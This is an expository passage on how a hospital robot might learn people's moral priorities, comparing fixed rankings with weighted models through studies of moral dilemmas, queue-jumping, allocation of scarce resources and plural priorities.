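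Another reply is that there is no agreed moral truth for the majority to get wrong. Noothigattu and colleagues reason that, since ethicists have argued over principles for centuries, society's view may be the best available substitute for agreed principles. Expert committees also sometimes leave the hard questions open. Awad and colleagues cite a German committee on automated vehicles, formed in 2016, which prohibited offsetting victims against one another but said that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

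But disagreement among experts doesn't show that no answer is better than another, and if it did, the majority's answer would be no better than the minority's. The argument from people's right to be heard is stronger because it doesn't depend on the majority being correct, but it does require asking the people the robot affects. A ranking learned only from hospital staff would lack this justification, since patients are among the people the robot endangers, deceives or overtakes in the queue.

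## Do people's moral choices follow a fixed ranking?

A learner can produce a ranking from almost any set of answers, but the ranking describes a nurse's priorities only if her answers are stable, she never lets many small wrongs outweigh a large one, and her priorities stay the same across wards. The evidence on these assumptions comes from questions about kidneys, life jackets, queues and a scarce cure rather than robots' plans, so it applies to the hospital robot only by analogy.

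### Would people give the same answer twice?

In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people to make the same kidney-allocation choices repeatedly. Several of the same researchers studied the problem again in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025). Flanigan and Si cite both studies as evidence that people's answers to pairwise comparisons can be unstable.

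An unstable answer may be noise or a change of mind, and the program should treat the two differently. Suppose a nurse answers the same question in each of five sessions. If she switches back and forth between the lift plan and the ward plan, she is probably wavering. If she picks the lift plan twice and then the ward plan three times, she may have changed her mind, and the program should drop her first two answers instead of averaging them with the later ones.

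Random errors are manageable. If the nurse gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently on each occasion, she will contradict herself on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of repeated questions, nearly twice her error rate. Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer would cut the error rate to 2.8%, but would require three times as many questions.

Repeating each question also makes the earlier test, which sets one danger against a growing number of lies, more informative. Someone who ranks danger above lying decides on the danger alone, so five lies are no harder to judge than one, and she should make mistakes about equally often in both cases. If she weighs amounts instead, her answers should vary most when the two sides nearly balance.

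Interviews give some evidence of this kind of difficulty. For a 2025 study of kidney allocation, Keswani and colleagues asked a participant to choose between a patient who would live 10 more years and had one dependent, and a patient who would live 20 more years and had none. The participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si searched the transcripts of 20 such interviews, each with three comparisons, for signs of indecision such as going back and forth, hedging and self-correction. They found at least one sign in 18 interviews, and in eight of those they found signs on two or more comparisons.

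People also hedge and correct themselves in ordinary speech, so these counts probably overstate how often the participants were torn. But a person who ranked dependents above years of life would have found the question about the two patients easy.

### Do small wrongs ever outweigh a large one?

Mohsin, Kang and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test of lexicographic choice in moral dilemmas, reported in *Learning Individual and Collective Priorities over Moral Dilemmas*. They asked 673 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, who should get the last life jacket on a crashing plane. The candidates differed in seven features: age, gender, health, income, number of dependents, chance of survival without the jacket, and how much the jacket would improve that chance. Each participant ranked two to four candidates in each of 17 scenarios, which yielded 30 pairwise choices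 per person.

The researchers then searched for the ranking of features that best reproduced each person's choices. On average, that ranking reproduced 79.8% of them, missing about six of the 30. Mohsin and colleagues see this as a sign that people may choose lexicographically, since guessing would get only half right.

That comparison flatters the ranking. Seven features have 5,040 strict orders, and the program also chose a direction for each feature, such as whether to favour the young or the old. This gives 645,120 possible rankings, and some of them would match well over half of 30 answers even if the person had tossed a coin each time. Predicting answers that the program hasn't seen is a better test. For this, Mohsin and colleagues used a faster, greedy search and compared it with other methods:

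| Method | Answers used for learning | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of features | 78% | 62% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of features) | 79% | 64% |
| Decision tree | 82% | 64% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 84% | 65% |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 90% | 64% |

The ranking does almost as well as the other methods on new answers, but all five do badly. Each method learned from only about 24 of a person's answers. By the formula for random choices given earlier, a learner choosing among 645,120 possible rankings would need about 164 answers to be 95% confident of finding one that is at least 90% right, even if the person made no mistakes. With so little data, neither the ranking's low score nor its near-tie with the weighted sum shows whether people use rankings.

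Mohsin and colleagues also asked participants to rate the importance of each feature from 0 to 10. The order of these ratings agreed only weakly with the best-fitting ranking, with an average correlation of 0.37 on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Many people's choices fitted a ranking with income and gender above the chances of survival, although participants on average rated income and gender least important. Some may not have wanted to admit that income influenced them.

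The researchers conclude that dilemmas are probably a better way to learn people's priorities than ratings. Rankings built from ratings reproduced 65.2% of choices, compared with 79.8% for the best-fitting rankings. But the program selected and scored the best-fitting rankings on the same choices. On new choices, the learned rankings reproduced 62.2%. The rankings built from ratings also had some advantage, because the program chose the direction of each feature to fit people's answers. Still, with only a couple of dozen choices per person, asking people to rate features may work about as well as inferring their priorities from their choices.

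Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) defend a rival account in *A Moral Trade-Off System Produces Intuitive Judgments That Are Rational and Coherent*. In their model, the mind scores each available option by a weighted function of moral values and picks the one it rates most right. They argue that this explains why people facing a dilemma often settle on a coherent compromise.

Compromises are a problem for rankings. Suppose the robot has three routes:

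| Route | Dangers | Lies | Total if a danger weighs 3 and a lie weighs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Mixed | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Honest | 3 | 0 | 9 |

A nurse who uses these weights picks the mixed route, which has the lowest total, but a nurse who follows a ranking never does. If danger ranks higher than lying, the cautious route is best, and if lying ranks higher, the honest route is best. If the two share a rank, the totals are 7, 4 and 3, so the honest route is best again. The mixed route does even worse if the nurse notes only whether each feature is present, because it is then the only route with both wrongs.

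The nurse's choice is still coherent. Coherence requires only that her choices follow a single order of the routes from best to worst, which her weights guarantee. She therefore never prefers one route to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. A ranking of features also requires that this order come from comparing the routes one rank at a time, so a program that learns rankings can classify coherent choices as inconsistent.

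Other evidence supports a ranking. Flanigan and Si review psychological work on "protected" and "sacred" values, which people refuse to trade against anything else. Someone who would never let the robot deceive a patient about their diagnosis, whatever the benefit, treats honesty in that case much like a top-ranked feature. The same person might be willing to weigh queue-jumping against delay. If many people are like this, a ranking would describe their most serious concerns well but their everyday ones poorly. A designer could then keep the ranks but let features within a rank have different weights, which would allow trade-offs only between minor wrongs.

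### When one person has several priorities

Flanigan and Si raise another difficulty, which they call internal pluralism. One person may hold several priorities that each have real authority for her, and some may concern the machine's whole pattern of behaviour rather than any single decision.

Formally, each priority j has a utility uⱼ(F) for every decision rule F, where a rule specifies what the machine does in every possible case. To answer a question about case x, the person has to work out what her priorities imply for that case alone. Take some rule F as the background, and compare two versions of it that differ only in choosing y or y′ in case x:

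Δⱼ(F) = uⱼ(F with y at x) − uⱼ(F with y′ at x).

If this difference is the same for every background, the priority is separable, and the person can apply it without knowing what the machine does elsewhere. "Avoid danger" is usually separable. If its sign depends on the background, the priority is inseparable, and the person must combine the differences over all backgrounds, for instance by averaging them, before weighing her priorities against one another.

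Suppose two patients, Ada and Bill, both need the lift on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a nurse wants each of them to go first once. On Monday, the robot should let Bill go first if Ada will go first on Tuesday, and let Ada go first if Bill will go first on Tuesday. These two possibilities count equally and cancel out, so the nurse's wish for turn-taking gives her no reason to choose one patient over the other on either day.

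In their main theorem, Flanigan and Si prove that if a priority cancels out like this on every question, removing it leaves the person's answers to all pairwise questions unchanged, except perhaps for how noisy they are. More data can't help, because someone who cares deeply about turn-taking and someone who doesn't care about it at all can give the same answers.

A program that doesn't account for this can go badly wrong. Suppose 90% of the nurse's concern is for taking turns and 10% is for favouring Ada, a relative. All her answers will favour Ada, so the program will learn to put Ada first every time. By the nurse's own standards, taking turns scores 0.95 out of 1, and the learned rule scores 0.1.

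A priority that only partly cancels out can be just as misleading. Suppose a person wants patients to go first in about 55% of conflicts over the lift and visitors in 45%, and there are two conflicts to settle. A policy's failure is the sum of the squared gaps between the actual shares and these targets. If visitors win the other conflict, letting patients win this one reduces the failure by 0.6. If patients win the other conflict, letting visitors win this one reduces it by only 0.4. On average, choosing patients does better in each conflict, so the person chooses them both times. A program that assumes separability will conclude that patients should always go first, although the person wanted an almost even split.

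The theorem is about weighted priorities, but Flanigan and Si say that it also holds for other ways of combining them, as long as adding a priority doesn't change how the rest trade off. Lexicographic comparison seems to fit that description, and a short argument gives the same result for ranks. Turn-taking supports both answers to every question equally, so the options always tie on it and the comparison moves on to the next feature. The nurse will give the same answers whether she puts turn-taking first or last, so her choices can't reveal its rank.

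The cancellation depends on Flanigan and Si's assumption that a person gives no special importance to any particular background. A real nurse may have a specific background in mind. If she knows that Bill has waited behind Ada all week, she will probably choose Bill out of concern for turn-taking. Unless the program has information about the past week, it would mistake her answer for a preference for Bill.

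Plural priorities can also leave a person torn over a question that involves only a single case. Flanigan and Si's model keeps the evidence for each option separate instead of recording only the difference. If s⁺ is the total weight of the priorities that favour one plan and s⁻ the total for the other, the person is in conflict when

|s⁺ − s⁻| < τ · (s⁺ + s⁻),

where τ is a threshold that says how one-sided the evidence has to be. If the total itself is too small, she is indifferent instead. Suppose danger has a weight of 0.5, lying 0.3 and unfairness 0.2. Between the ward plan and the lift plan, the evidence is 0.5 on each side, and the nurse is completely torn. A ranking with danger at the top would choose the lift plan without any sign that the case was difficult.

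### Do priorities change with the situation?

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied queue-jumping, one of the wrongs the robot considers. They recruited 407 people on Mechanical Turk and kept the answers of the 301 who passed attention checks. Each person read short stories about someone wanting to cut in line at a deli (12 stories), a bathroom (seven) or airport security (six), and judged whether it was acceptable. Participants also estimated the delay, the benefit to the person cutting in and the harm to those waiting, and considered what would happen if people were always allowed to cut in for that reason.

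Awad and colleagues observe that people readily accept some exceptions to the rule against cutting in line. In one example, a deli customer who has dropped his spoon can probably get another without queueing. Someone who wants a glass of tap water usually can too, but someone who wants to buy a soda can't, even if serving the soda takes no longer. Awad and colleagues propose that people follow a simple rule by default and use slower reasoning to decide when to override it. People may consider the outcome, or whether everyone could agree to let people act that way. To model this reasoning, the researchers extend CP-nets, the conditional preferences described earlier, with variables for the situation and for how people evaluate it.

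These exceptions don't necessarily require a changing ranking. As with the passenger who urgently needs a doctor, the ethical rule could include the difference, by counting a queue-jump as unfair only if the person wants what the others are queueing for. But a rule that evaluates a single plan can't account for what would happen if everyone did it, because that depends on how often the situation arises. A robot that jumps the queue once with an urgent medicine does little harm, but 30 robots with the same permission could keep visitors out of the lift all day.

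Stronger evidence that priorities change would be people reversing their order of concern as circumstances change. Chen, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, looked for such reversals in the allocation of a scarce cure during an imaginary epidemic. As motivation, they cite the case of Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans, which could not evacuate all its patients when a storm struck. The staff first favoured the most vulnerable, but over several days they moved towards doing the most good overall.

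In the experiment, 33 people on Mechanical Turk each answered 20 questions. Every question compared two policies that gave the cure to one group at a time, and showed how many people in each group would be cured, die or remain at risk. The six groups were elderly people, medically vulnerable people, caregivers, people who had followed public-health advice, military personnel and essential workers. Participants also explained each choice in writing.

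Chen and colleagues modelled each person's view of an allocation as

R = Σ wᵢ · min(xᵢ, cᵢ),

where xᵢ is the share of group i that has been cured, wᵢ is the group's weight and cᵢ is the share that the person considers enough. Suppose caregivers have a weight of 3 up to 40%, and elderly people a weight of 2 up to 90%. The next dose should go to a caregiver until 40% of caregivers are cured. After that, further doses for caregivers add nothing, and elderly people take priority.

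On average, participants gave caregivers the highest priority while few people had been cured. As the cure spread, elderly people and people who had followed public-health advice rose in priority. Military personnel started slightly ahead of medically vulnerable people and essential workers, but soon fell to last place. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is too small to establish statistical significance.

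The model also produces some of this pattern. Chen and colleagues note that the average value of curing a group levels off as more of its members are cured, which matches the intuition of diminishing benefits. But with positive weights, the formula makes every individual curve level off, so the average must too. The formula didn't influence the written explanations, but these can be hard to interpret. One participant wrote only, "Large number of elderly and medically vulnerable are cured", which may just describe the result of the chosen policy.

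A fixed ranking could still work even if people do care less about a group once enough of its members are cured. The designer could define a feature such as "passes over a group in which fewer than 40% are cured". Once the group reached 40%, the feature would stop applying, so the robot's behaviour would change while the ranks stayed the same. However, somebody has to know the threshold in advance, and Chen and colleagues had to learn thresholds separately for each person and group.

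### Keeping a separate ranking for each context

The alternative is to accept that priorities change and store several sets of them. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot that is helping one person when another asks for help. Each user's profile gives statements such as "give precedence to elderly people" a rank from 1 to 5, and the ranks can differ between contexts such as a mall and a hospital.

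In their example, the robot is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when Bob, who is elderly, asks the way to the pharmacy. The robot evaluates both requests from each user's point of view by adding up the ranks that apply:

| Profile | Alice's request (small child + urgency) | Bob's request (elderly) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's | 4 + 3 = 7 | 2 |
| Bob's | 5 + 3 = 8 | 4 |

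Both profiles favour Alice, so the robot keeps helping her. It reaches such results by simulating a negotiation in which it makes offers for each user in turn, revealing one more of that user's circumstances with each offer. One side accepts when the other's request scores higher under its own profile. If neither side accepts, the robot uses a default rule such as first come, first served.

Because the robot adds the numbers, they work as weights, not as ranks in the sense used here. Bob gives 5 to people with a small child and 3 each to disabled people and people in a hurry. Under his profile, a disabled person in a hurry scores 6 and would go ahead of someone with a small child. Under lexicographic comparison, the person with the child would go first. But separate profiles don't depend on addition, so a designer could use them with true rankings.

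Reichert and colleagues tested the system in simulation with ten invented users. They ran each of the 45 possible pairs twice, so that each user interrupted the other once. In all 90 cases, the robot's decision matched the one the researchers had worked out by hand. This shows that the program follows the profiles correctly, but not that people's priorities differ between contexts or that people can state them accurately.

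Using a separate ranking for each context multiplies the amount of data needed. Users of this system have to rank every statement themselves, so the researchers consider a list of 100 statements unrealistic. For the hospital robot, three locations by day and by night make six contexts. With five features, a nurse would have to state 30 ranks. Learning the six rankings from choices between random pairs of plans would take 558 choices, at 93 per ranking. Well-chosen questions could reduce this to about 48, if the planner can supply suitable pairs of plans.

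Most of those answers would be redundant if her priorities were nearly the same everywhere. A learner could start with one ranking for all six contexts and use MaxSAT to allow an exception only where it explains enough answers to outweigh a penalty. The robot also has to recognise which context it is in. If a corridor serves both the emergency department and an ordinary ward, the robot may apply the wrong ranking even if it has learned both correctly.

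### When is an imperfect ranking still worth having?

None of this evidence shows that people in general choose by a fixed ranking, and compromises and protected values suggest that many do so only in part. But a hospital may still want a ranking as a policy, without claiming that it describes how anyone thinks. Staff can read a ranking quickly, object to it, and check whether the robot has followed it. Mohsin and colleagues similarly argue for models that people can interpret, because the stakes in moral dilemmas are high.

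People often support policies that differ from their case-by-case judgments. A nurse might approve of a particular lie and still want a robot that never trades danger against lies, because she doesn't trust its estimates of danger or because patients need to know what to expect. If so, her answers about individual routes are poor evidence of the policy she wants.

This defence of rankings is weaker when the alternative is a short list of weights, because "danger 5, lying 2, unfairness 1" is almost as easy to read as a ranking. The ranking's main remaining advantage is that a single rank explains each decision. That is useful to a patient who asks why the robot lied to her, but it can't justify a large loss of accuracy.

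In the life-jacket study, the ranking was only two or three percentage points less accurate than the other methods on new answers. For a robot that makes 50 contested choices a day, that means one or two more routes that staff would reject. But the gap might grow with more data. If people weigh amounts, a weighted model will keep improving after a ranking has found the best order and stopped improving.

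A fairer measure would use only questions that a person answers the same way every time, so that errors can't be attributed to noise in the answers. Suppose a weighted model predicts 95% of these settled answers. If a ranking predicts 93%, its simplicity is probably worth the lost accuracy. If it predicts 80%, a robot using the ranking would overrule 15 more settled judgments in every 100 than one using the weighted model, just to make its decisions easier to explain. There is no exact cut-off, but a loss of more than about five in every 100 would be hard to defend to the people affected.

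A smaller loss can also defeat the defence if the errors occur in serious cases. In the simulation by Flanigan and Si described earlier, where undecided people fell back on their top feature, choices based on the learned weights lost only 1.1% of the available benefit on average, but 17% in the worst case. A ranking also carries this risk because its errors always favour the higher feature, however many lesser wrongs are on the other side.

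Before adopting a ranking as policy, a hospital should show staff and patients the routes on which it contradicts their settled answers, starting with the most serious. If they still prefer the simple rule after seeing the robot tell 30 lies to avoid one dangerous dash, the mismatch with their earlier choices is not a reason to reject it. If they don't, the ranking is not justified as a policy either, even if it predicts 98% of their other answers.
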